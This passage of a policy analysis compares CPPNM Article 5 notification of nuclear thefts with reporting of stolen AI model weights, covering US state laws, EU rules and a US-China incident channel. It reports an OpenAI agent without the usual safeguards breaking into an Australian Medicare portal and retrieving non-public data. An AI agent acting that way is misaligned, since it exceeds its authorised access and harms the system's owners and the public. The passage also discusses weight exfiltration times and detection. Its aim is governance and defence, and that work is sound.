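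The first message to another government is not documented. According to the IAEA (2008), South Africa discussed the raid at the IAEA Board's meeting that month and invited experts to visit and learn from it. Members of the Board therefore knew within about three weeks, though they could have read about it earlier in the newspapers. South Africa presented the visit as a way to help other states improve their security, rather than to warn neighbours about armed men who had escaped.

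### Libya: missing uranium concentrate, 2023

On 14 March 2023, IAEA inspectors visited a Libyan site that the government did not control and found that ten drums were not where Libya had declared them to be. The drums contained about 2.5 tons of natural uranium in the form of ore concentrate. The Director General told member states about the missing uranium in a confidential statement the next day, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tons of uranium missing from Libyan site, IAEA tells member states* (2023).

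Uranium ore concentrate is probably nuclear material under Article 1, despite the word "ore" in its name, because a mill has already extracted the uranium from the ore. Libya had been a party to the CPPNM since 2000, but an unexplained loss does not trigger the duty to tell other states about a theft. AFP's *IAEA says 2.5 tons of uranium missing from Libyan site* (2023) notes that the site was outside the regulatory control of Libya's own authorities. The IAEA's inspectors may have known about the loss before the government did.

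The statement had much the same practical effect as an Article 5 notice. It was not legally one, because the duty falls on states and the IAEA is not a party to the Convention. It also reached some governments that the Convention's list of contacts would have missed, such as neighbouring Egypt, which belongs to the IAEA but had not joined the Convention.

One day is very fast, but it is measured from the inspection. The IAEA had planned to visit in 2022 but postponed the trip because of the region's security situation, so the drums could have been missing for months. On 24 March the IAEA told member states that inspectors had found most of the uranium at the same site, according to Reuters' *IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for* (2023).

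The first message was therefore partly a false alarm, and the correction took nine days. That seems a small drawback, because if the drums had really been on their way across the Sahara, neighbouring governments would have had a week or more to look for them. The case gives some support for telling other states about a suspicious loss before anyone has proved a theft. The drafters chose not to require this in Article 5.

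### Mexico: a stolen cobalt-60 source, 2013

In December 2013, thieves near Mexico City stole a truck carrying a hospital's cobalt-60 source. Mexico told the IAEA, which announced the theft two days after it happened. Article 5 did not apply, because cobalt-60 is not nuclear material under the Convention, but Mexico still gave notice faster than Iraq did when Iraq cited Article 5. Mexico probably acted quickly because the danger was immediate. Anyone who opened the container could receive a fatal dose of radiation, so the authorities needed the public to know what was in the truck.

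### Ukraine: the first week of the invasion, 2022

Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site soon after the invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022. Ukraine's nuclear regulator reported on the country's facilities using an event notice form, which appears to be the kind used on the IAEA's emergency website. *Martial law declared* (Bizhko, 2022), the update of 2 March, gives the state of each site at 10 a.m. that day. It lists the event date as 24 February, but since it is an update, the six-day gap does not show how long Ukraine took to send its first message.

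According to the form, the operating power plants were working normally and their physical protection systems were running. But nobody had relieved the staff at Chernobyl, the radiation monitoring system for the zone around it was offline, and shelling had damaged a transformer at a radioactive waste site run from Kharkiv. The form contains no reference to a theft or a treaty, and the box for the type of event is empty.

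On the same day, Ukraine sent the IAEA an appeal signed by the energy minister, the head of the regulator and the head of the state nuclear company. It described the seizure of Chernobyl as having all the signs of nuclear terrorism. The signatories wanted the IAEA to ask NATO to close the airspace over Ukraine's nuclear sites, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine decries Russia’s seizure of Chernobyl NPP as “nuclear terrorism”*. The appeal was aimed at ministers, and the form would have been more useful to a neighbouring country's radiation experts.

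Other Ukrainian officials relied on the Early Notification Convention, which covers nuclear accidents. The National Commission for Radiation Protection of Ukraine, which advises parliament, argued that the occupation was itself a radiation accident because Ukrainian law defines an accident partly as a loss of control over a nuclear facility. It accused the IAEA of disregarding the convention by continuing to report that there was no danger. It also cited three other nuclear agreements, but not the CPPNM.

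Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) also mentions allegations that someone stole radioactive material from Ukrainian nuclear facilities. "Radioactive" covers far more than the uranium and plutonium in Article 1, so Article 5 may not have applied. The same report describes a letter of 4 March 2022 in which Ukraine warned that it could not guarantee full implementation of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention during the war. That letter concerned a different treaty, and its warning was too general for a border guard to know what to look for. The allegations are too vague, and any related message too uncertain, to count as a documented notice of theft.

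### Ukraine: the strike on a spent-fuel store, 2026

At about 02:05 on 7 June 2026, a drone hit Ukraine's central store for spent reactor fuel, in the exclusion zone around Chernobyl. The strike damaged an office used by the IAEA and the building where the store receives fuel, but radiation stayed within normal limits. Ukrainian prosecutors blamed the Russian armed forces, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian strike damages IAEA office near Chornobyl* (2026). Russia had not commented when the first reports appeared.

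The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) carried the IAEA's statement that Ukraine had told it of the attack at 11:24 Ukrainian time, so Ukraine took at most nine hours and 19 minutes to inform the agency. The IAEA already had staff in the Chernobyl zone. When an earlier drone strike hit the shelter over the destroyed reactor in February 2025, IAEA staff there heard the explosion from their rooms, and Ukraine told them what had caused it, according to the IAEA's *Update 275* (2025).

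Ukraine also contacted other governments directly. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy wrote that the foreign and energy ministries were making sure that "each of our partners knows what has happened", as Bloomberg's *Ukraine says drone hit nuclear fuel storage facility near Chernobyl* reports.

Those partners were not necessarily the states most at risk. The exclusion zone reaches the border with Belarus, an ally of Russia that Zelenskyy is unlikely to have counted as a partner. If radiation had escaped while the wind was blowing north, the sabotage duties would have called for informing Belarus first. Belarus could have learned of the strike through the IAEA, but it is unclear whether Ukraine told it directly.

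Leaving aside the exclusion for armed forces, the strike may well have met the amended Convention's definition of sabotage, because an attack on a spent-fuel store could endanger people through radiation. But radiation readings were normal, so Ukraine had no reason to think the strike was likely to affect other states. Ukraine therefore probably did more than Article 5 required.

Ukraine also had its own reasons to spread the news. The IAEA's Board was due to meet the next day, and Ukraine wanted a clear assessment of the attack by then. Its foreign ministry urged governments and companies to reduce co-operation with Russia's nuclear industry and to start no new projects with it, according to Cooperativa's *Dron ruso impactó depósito de combustible nuclear cerca de la central* (2026). The energy ministry cited international law and the IAEA's safety principles, but not the Convention, in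 its statement in UNN's *IAEA must respond to Russia's strike* (2026).

The first accounts were partly unreliable. On the day of the strike, the Director General of the IAEA described nuclear material stored "just meters away" from the damaged building. His team later visited the store and reported that the nearest containers were empty and that the spent fuel was several hundred metres away. Early notices will often contain mistakes like this, which is a reason to follow them up but not to delay them.

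### How the exclusion for armed forces complicates the sabotage duties

Article 2(4)(b) of the amended Convention excludes "activities of armed forces during an armed conflict" where the law of war governs them, and the official activities of a state's military forces where other rules of international law govern those. The law of war therefore governs a missile strike on a reactor, and the Convention does not require the attacking state to prosecute its own pilots.

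It is less clear whether the exclusion also frees the attacked state from its duty to inform others. On a wide reading it does, because "sabotage" triggers the duty, and an attack that the Convention does not govern cannot be sabotage for the purposes of Article 5. A government could then stay silent about radioactive smoke from a bombed reactor without breaking this treaty.

On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers only what the armed forces do. A call from Ukraine's regulator to Poland is not an activity of armed forces, so the duty to make it would still apply. The definition of sabotage supports this reading because it makes no exception for soldiers. The purpose of the duty supports it too, since fallout is equally dangerous to a neighbour whoever caused it.

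The narrow reading seems better for sabotage that has already happened, but it is harder to apply to threats. Without the exclusion, the duty to warn another state of a threat would require a government planning an air strike on a foreign reactor to warn the target. The exclusion presumably prevents this, because planning an attack is an activity of the armed forces. But on the narrow reading, a third state whose civilian intelligence service discovered the plan would still have to act.

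The exclusion also depends on who carried out the attack, which governments often dispute. A week before the strike on the fuel store, Russia claimed that a Ukrainian drone had hit the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces occupy. Ukraine's military denied it. IAEA staff confirmed a drone attack there. It was an act of war on either side's account, but the exclusion would not apply if saboteurs unconnected to any army had flown the drone. On the wide reading, a state might not know whether it had a duty until long after its neighbours needed the information.

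Ukraine's prosecutors opened their investigation of the June 2026 strike under the criminal code's article on the laws of war, but in the same announcement they called the strike nuclear terrorism. Their use of that article suggests that the exclusion applies, although "nuclear terrorism" sounds more like the crimes that the Convention was written to punish.

Occupation also makes it harder to carry out the duty to inform others after sabotage. The duty falls on the party in whose territory the sabotage happened, which for Zaporizhzhia is Ukraine under international law. But Ukraine does not run the plant and may not have its radiation readings. Russia has the readings, but if it accepted the duty by claiming the plant is in its territory, other states would reject the claim. The IAEA's inspectors at the plant partly solve this problem, because they can report what they see without settling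 whose territory it is.

The exclusion also applies to theft. If soldiers took uranium from an occupied laboratory, a government could argue on the wide reading that it did not have to notify anyone. The exclusion could not have affected Iraq in 2014, because the 1979 text has no such clause and, according to the IAEA, Iraq has not accepted the amendment. If the amended text had applied, lawyers could have argued about whether the militants in Mosul were "armed forces" or just an armed group.

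The Early Notification Convention, the other treaty on notification, avoids most of these problems because it has no similar exclusion for armed forces. Whatever Article 5 means, that treaty would probably require notification if a bombed civilian reactor were leaking radiation across a border. The main gap is an attack, or a threat of one, that releases no radiation.

### Speed and choice of channel

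The fastest documented messages took hours or days, and the slowest took months. Ukraine told the IAEA about the June 2026 strike within about nine hours, and the IAEA told its members about the Libyan drums in a day. Iraq's message took 29 days. Georgia took about eleven months to report its seizure to the IAEA.

The fast messages mostly came where Article 5 probably required nothing, as after the drone strike and the theft of the Mexican cobalt, so legal duty does not explain the difference in speed. Immediate danger explains more of it, because an explosion or an exposed radiation source requires an instant response. In smuggling cases, police may want to find the rest of the gang before they tell anyone, and a seized vial of uranium no longer threatens the public. However, the stock it came from may still be a threat, so a delay of months is worrying.

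Some of these figures also measure different things. The Moldovan figure is an upper limit, because the Senate report gives no date for the message. Georgia took eleven months to tell the IAEA formally, but it told the United States much earlier. For Libya, the count starts when inspectors found the loss, not when the drums went missing.

Governments seem to have told whoever could give them what they needed. Georgia needed a laboratory and turned to the United States. Moldova was looking for a fugitive in Russia, and someone notified Russia. Iraq wanted help against the militants and wrote to the United Nations, while Ukraine wanted a response from the IAEA and its partners. This is sensible, but the test under Article 5 is which states appear to be concerned, and in these examples those states only partly overlap with the ones that could help. A government looking for help might leave out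 states like the North African country in the Moldovan case and Belarus in the Ukrainian one.

None of the documented messages is known to have gone through an Article 5 contact point. This is only weak evidence that states do not use them, because calls between contact points are the messages least likely to become public. The cases do show that governments are willing to use other channels when they want to be heard.

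### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A case usually becomes public because someone wanted publicity, police made arrests, or a confidential document leaked. The Libyan messages are known because Reuters saw them, and the notification to Russia about the Moldovan arrests is known from one sentence in a staff report. If a government told its neighbour about stolen uranium and the neighbour's police quickly found it, both governments might keep the matter quiet, so the cases where the duty worked best may be the hardest to find.

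The list also leaves out the worst failures, because it includes only cases with a documented message, and a government that conceals a theft sends none. It therefore can't show how often governments conceal thefts. Because the list is biased in both directions, nobody can use it to calculate what share of thefts led to a notice.

Events without a documented notice can also be poor tests of the duty. In August 2014, someone drained the oil from a turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor in a suspected act of sabotage. But the sabotage duties did not enter into force until May 2016, so Belgium would not have breached them by staying silent.

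Cases involving war or weak government are also overrepresented. Iraq had lost Mosul, Libya did not control the site with the drums, and Ukraine was under attack. The smuggling cases began with a sale, long after the original theft. The theft duty seems best suited to a case in which a government finds uranium missing from a guarded civilian plant, concludes that someone stole it and warns the country next door. The public record contains no clear example of such a case.

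| Case | Did Article 5 require a notice? | Who told whom | Time taken | Channel | Cited Article 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, February 2006: uranium seizure | Probably not at first; Georgia joined in October 2006 | Georgia told the United States, later the IAEA | About 11 months to the IAEA; sooner to the United States | Direct request for help; ITDB | Not known |
| South Africa, November 2007: Pelindaba break-in | Only if it was a credible threat of theft | South Africa discussed it with the IAEA Board | At most about 3 weeks | Board meeting | Not known |
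| Moldova, June 2011: uranium seizure | Probably, if the uranium was civilian | Someone, presumably Moldova, notified Russia | At most 3 months | Not known | Not known |
| Mexico, December 2013: cobalt-60 theft | No; not nuclear material | Mexico told the IAEA | At most 2 days | Direct report to the IAEA | Not known |
| Iraq, June 2014: uranium compounds in Mosul | No; the Convention did not yet bind Iraq | Iraq told the United Nations | 29 days after the city fell | Letter for the Security Council | Yes |
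| Libya, March 2023: missing uranium concentrate | Probably not; an unexplained loss | The IAEA told its member states | 1 day after the inspection | Confidential statement | Not known |
| Ukraine, March 2022: condition of nuclear sites | Probably not; no theft or likely effect abroad reported | Ukraine's regulator reported to others | Not known; the form is an update | Event notice form | No |
| Ukraine, June 2026: strike on spent-fuel store | Probably not; no likely effect abroad | Ukraine told the IAEA and its partners | At most 9 hours 19 minutes to the IAEA | Direct report to the IAEA; ministries | Not in the public statements |

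## Who is told now when AI model weights are stolen

No treaty in force seems to require one government to tell another that someone has stolen AI model weights. Existing legal duties fall mainly on developers, who must report certain incidents to a regulator. In California and New York, developers must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

### The record so far

As of late 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider broke in and copied the weights of one of its most advanced models. The nearest confirmed cases are leaks by people who had legitimate access. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, the French company Mistral acknowledged that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of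 one of Mistral's models. Both leaks were weight theft in a broad sense, because the copies were unauthorised, but the weights were soon on public websites, so governments did not need to hear about the leaks from each other.

The public might never learn of a quieter theft. Copying weights leaves the original files in place, so an inventory check like those that reveal missing uranium would find nothing wrong. A developer that did discover the copying might not announce it.

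An older incident shows how a company may decide whom to tell. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about its technology, the New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems that hold the models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a security service would have been better able to judge that.

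Governments have complained more openly about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of using it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation differs from weight theft because the other firm sees only the model's output, so a law or treaty that applied only to copied weights would not cover it.

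Developers treat weight theft as a serious risk. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the security around the weights of its most capable model at the time, partly by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weight files are very large, so this limit forces a thief to copy them slowly or risk setting off an alarm. But Anthropic's policy excluded state programmes that specifically target the company from the scope of that security standard, even though thefts by such programmes are the most likely to become an international matter.

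In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government also asked agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal insiders. This request is about preventing theft and does not specify whom to tell after one occurs.

### What developers must report

Three sets of rules come closest to a duty to report weight theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws for developers of the most powerful models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

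| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In effect since January 2026 | In effect from January 2027 | Published in July 2025 |
| Does it name weight theft? | Yes, as "exfiltration" | Yes, in similar terms | Yes, as "exfiltration" |
| Must the theft cause harm first? | Yes, death or bodily injury | Yes, as in California | Apparently not |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 5 days after the developer becomes aware |
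| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Must the recipient tell another state? | No | No | No duty towards states outside the EU |

SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This condition matters more than the deadlines, because a developer that discovers a theft before anyone has used the stolen model does not have to report it under that clause.

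SB 53 also requires a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This does not clearly fill the gap, because a theft of weights normally counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to an injury.

New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2025. It covered theft of model weights if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, so a developer could have had to report the theft before anyone was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, but the amended law closely follows California's definition.

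The EU code sets a separate five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights. The binding duty is in the AI Act, which requires reports of "serious incidents" and defines these by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could therefore dispute whether that duty applies to a theft that has done no damage yet. The code is better read as requiring a report of the theft itself, since it gives such breaches their own deadline, but a developer that has not signed the code could more easily dispute the duty.

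Suppose a criminal group copies a Californian company's best model on 1 March 2027, and the company finds out on 3 March. If the company has signed the code, it should tell the AI Office in Brussels by 8 March. It does not have to tell California or New York. In June the group uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The two states' deadlines could start only then, once the company learned of the connection. The AI Office could therefore know about the theft three months before California's own emergency office, unless the company had told California voluntarily.

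Securities and Exchange Commission rules also require companies listed on an American stock exchange to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The theft of a leading model from Alphabet or Meta could well qualify. Any foreign government could read the disclosure, though the US Attorney General can delay it for reasons of national security or public safety. Whether a company must disclose a theft depends on the effect on shareholders, which may have little to do with the danger to another country.

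### What regulators may pass on

None of these rules requires the recipient of a report to warn a foreign government. California's Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. The list does not include other countries, which is unsurprising because foreign relations are a federal matter. Before forwarding a report, the office must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

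The AI Act gives European officials somewhat more freedom. The Commission and member states may, but do not have to, exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have a confidentiality arrangement. A country without such an arrangement could go uninformed about a theft even if the thieves were there.

The company is therefore the only party likely to give notice across a border. An American developer that reports to the EU informs a foreign authority without going through the US government. This could be quick, but which countries are told depends on where the company sells. A country where it does no business may have no regulator that the company must tell and no right to be told by the regulators that know.

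### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

A 2026 case shows how slowly such news can travel when a company tells a foreign government directly. The case involved unauthorised access by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own), not the theft of model weights.

The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

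The main evidence for what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events.

| Step | Australian date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days after the break-in |
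| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | At least 29 days after OpenAI recorded it |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity co-ordinator learn of it | About 19 September | Nine days after the email |

OpenAI found the break-in during a review of billions of past agent runs, which partly explains the first delay. The company then took another four weeks to write an email, which is harder to explain. Four weeks is nearly twice the 15-day limit in California's SB 53, though that law probably did not apply because nobody was hurt.

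The email was fairly useful. In it, OpenAI described what the agent had been able to do on the server, reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency then spent several days confirming that the weakness was real. A named contact with someone on duty, as Article 5 might provide for a stolen container of uranium, could have saved a day or two at the start and perhaps more of the nine days that followed, but it would not have shortened the 83 days before the email.

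Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes his complaint that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". If that is right, the US government had not warned Australia earlier either, though it may not have known. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and promised to find out why his government's systems had missed the intrusion.

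The messages show that officials in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. When a government relies on a company for the facts, the company decides when to release them, and it has its own reputation to protect.

OpenAI seems to have spoken to American officials much sooner after its models' July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A person familiar with the matter said OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The comparison is imperfect, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI published its account, so OpenAI could no longer keep it secret. Still, a company is likely to have better contacts in its own government than in a foreign one.

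Both incidents also differ from weight theft in who was at fault. OpenAI had to admit that its own systems had broken into someone else's. A developer whose weights were stolen would be the victim, so it might be more willing to call the police, but perhaps no more willing to tell a foreign government, particularly if doing so would reveal how weak its security had been.

### The channel between the United States and China

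The first arrangement for governments to tell each other about AI incidents may be between the two main rivals, the United States and China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out export controls on chips. Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

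China confirmed this the next day. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes "a communication channel for AI-related incidents", alongside a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The American announcement in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) is almost the same, but calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, the Trump administration's preferred term. Neither account defines an incident. The Associated Press called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details" in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

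The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, lead it and had held a first session by the end of September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the subject the backing of two senior officials, but trade officials would not be the ones tracing a stolen file. A tariff dispute could also disrupt the dialogue.

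Bessent has given the clearest indication of what the US-China AI talks might cover. He suggested that they could deal with AI agents that nobody can control and with non-state groups gaining cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The second topic is related to weight theft, because a criminal or terrorist group could get such capabilities by stealing a capable model. But neither government's published description of the talks mentions stolen weights.

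Outside specialists expect the channel to start with incidents other than weight theft. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, the consultant Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country, much like the Australian case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both deliberate attacks that use AI and accidents during research. A theft that had not yet led to an attack would not fit any of these descriptions well.

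Triolo also points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The American state laws fall well short of the first requirement. If a company does not have to tell California about a theft until someone is hurt, officials in Washington may have nothing to pass to Beijing.

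Even with better information, the United States might not want to use this channel for weight theft. American officials who suspected Chinese state hackers would gain little by telling Beijing how much they knew. The accusations about distillation suggest that they would readily suspect China. They would have more reason to call if a criminal gang had taken the weights and might use them against both countries. The channel would also leave out every other country, including any where the gang was running the stolen model.

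Later news has added little about how it will work. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described it as a direct line for each government to warn the other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That sounds narrower than "AI-related incidents", but he did not explain what would count as serious.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI but does not mention the channel. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human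 control of military SI*.

Neither government seems to have announced that the channel is working, which office would answer, or how soon one side must alert the other. Until they do, it is better to assume that they have agreed to build the channel but cannot yet use it to send a warning.

### A treaty duty to share information about AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Article 25 gives parties a more general duty to exchange "relevant and useful information", as appropriate, about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

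A government could use that article to tell another government about stolen weights, for example if it feared the thieves would use the model to interfere in an election. But the article does not mention theft or set a deadline. The convention also does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and a government that wanted to keep the theft of a leading model quiet would probably say that its response was such an activity.

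## Which parts of Article 5 fit stolen model weights

Article 5's contact points would suit stolen model weights almost unchanged, as would its rule requiring notice of a theft even before it has hurt anyone. The duty to return stolen material would be nearly useless. Most of the other elements would need rewriting, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and can make any number of copies.

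| Element of Article 5 | Does it fit weights? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Named contact points | Yes | AI developers need contacts too |
| Unlawful taking as the trigger | Partly | Cover copying and well-founded suspicion of it; define which models count |
| Credible threats | Partly | Cover only specific threats, because attacks are constant |
| States "which appear to it to be concerned" | Poorly | Tell all participants a little and a few states more |
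| "As soon as possible" | Partly | Set deadlines, starting with the developer |
| Recovery and return | No | Preserve evidence and share what helps defenders |
| Confidentiality | Mostly | Include a short part that recipients may pass on |
| Military exclusion | Poorly | Exclude only models made solely for military use |

### How long copying takes

A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a file of about 1 terabyte. A byte is 8 bits, so over a connection of 1 gigabit per second

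copying time = (10¹² × 8 bits) / (10⁹ bits per second) = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

If the developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes just over nine days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to detect weights hidden in a model's answers, which could lengthen a theft from two days to more than a year.

If a thief splits 2 kg of uranium between two buyers, there is still only 2 kg to find, but a stolen model file can be copied. Each further copy takes another 2.2 hours at the original speed. If everyone who has the file passes it to one more person in each round, there will be 1,024 stolen copies after ten rounds, or about 22 hours. Thieves would probably share less, since a stolen model is worth more while few people have it, but police who seize one copy cannot know how many others exist.

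Because a stock check would miss the theft, the developer has to notice odd traffic or behaviour, which can take time even when the thief's use is recorded. In March 2026 attackers stole an access key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 of free credits in three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). METR did not notice at once because its normal use was heavy and the key had no spending limit. The key gave access to public models, not to weights, and every use went through the developer's systems, leaving a record that someone running copied weights on their own computers would not create.

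### When the duty should begin

The words "theft, robbery or other unlawful taking" suggest that the victim no longer has what was taken. A government that wanted to stay silent could argue that copying weights is not taking them, because the owner still has them. A clause for weights should therefore cover unauthorised copying, including by people with lawful access, such as whoever leaked Meta's LLaMA.

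Article 5 gets the timing right because the duty begins with the theft, whereas under California's law it begins only after death or injury. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) supports the earlier trigger. It proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and weight theft requires an immediate response even if nobody has confirmed harm. Its precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a state must report even a single case of smallpox.

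They justify acting before harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the danger and its results. Weight theft clearly meets the last condition, since the developer may see the copying while a hospital on another continent sees the attack. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that a rule requiring confirmed harm may delay the report until it is too late to intervene. The likelihood of severe harm depends on the model and the thief, so that condition is harder to meet for weight theft in general.

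The proposal could also miss some weight thefts in practice, because its first filter excludes incidents that AI did not help cause. If human hackers copied the weights with ordinary tools, an official applying the filter literally could discard the case before reaching the rule on weight theft. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, but none was a theft of weights, so the tests could not have exposed this problem.

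When uranium is missing, the doubt is whether anyone stole it, whereas a developer may know that someone reached the weights but not whether they were copied, especially if the intruder deleted the logs. The "reason to know" test in the 1977 American draft would suit weights better than the adopted text, because a developer should not be able to avoid the duty by declining to investigate.

Defining which stolen weights should count is also harder. Article 1 defines nuclear material by its isotopes, which do not change from year to year. AI models range from harmless to dangerous without an obvious dividing line, and many developers publish their weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot claims its most powerful public model outperforms some leading closed ones in certain categories. If anyone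 can download an equally capable model, other governments gain little from hearing that someone stole a closed one.

The participating states would therefore need a list of dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and a way to test for them. They could end the duty for a model once equally capable weights were public. The clause should still focus on weights rather than a developer's secrets in general because, as RAND has argued, the weights are the combined result of a developer's investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

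### Warnings before a theft

The duty to report a credible threat is arguably more valuable for weights than for uranium, since nobody can undo the copying. If a developer in State A finds an intruder using a flaw in common server software, a report would let a developer in State C fix the same flaw before losing anything.

But leading developers and their partners face attacks all the time. SC Media reports that in May 2026 attackers ran a sustained campaign against METR's public systems, apparently to gain access to advanced models. If every such campaign counted as a credible threat, governments would receive so many warnings that they might stop reading them. The duty should cover specific threats, such as an employee offering weights for sale or an intruder reaching the systems that store them.

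The duty to report a theft can fall on any party, not only the victim's state, which also suits stolen weights. A foreign intelligence service may see an offer of stolen weights before the developer knows about the theft, and the service's government would then have to inform the developer's government.

### Whom to tell, including a suspected thief

In the earlier example of the missing uranium, State B was clearly concerned because the thief could drive there in less than an hour. Stolen weights, however, can be sent to a server 10,000 km away as easily as to one across the border.

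Some states can still help more than others. Police in the country where the first server received the file may be able to preserve that server's records. A 1-terabyte model needs at least that much fast memory to run normally, which usually means a server with several specialised AI chips, so states with many data centres could ask operators to look for the stolen model. But nobody can tell which state's banks or hospitals the thieves will attack, so "concerned" could reasonably mean one country or all of them.

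A better rule would have two levels. Every participating state would receive a short notice with the date of the theft, the model's dangerous abilities and advice on defence. States that could preserve evidence or search for the copy would also receive technical details. The informing government would have less discretion, but it would not have to guess who might be attacked.

The thief may also be one of the states that receive the notice. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to five American AI companies that a theft of advanced weights by China could wipe out the American lead (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). Nuclear smugglers have usually been criminals whom the notified states also wanted to catch. If the suspect is a state's intelligence service,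 notifying that state would reveal how much the victim knows.

Article 5 has no exception for states suspected of the theft, although Article 6 allows a government to withhold information that would jeopardise its security. A clause for weights should explicitly allow a government not to notify a state that it has good reason to suspect. But rivals readily suspect each other, so the United States and China might seldom have to notify each other.

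*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests another approach for uncertain cases. If a foreign link seems plausible, governments would use a technical channel set up beforehand to exchange limited evidence and clarify intentions before anyone made a public accusation. This makes sense when a criminal gang may have rented servers in the other country, but less so when the suspected thief is an intelligence service that still has access to the developer's network, since contacting its government might prompt it to hide the evidence.

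### Contact points and deadlines

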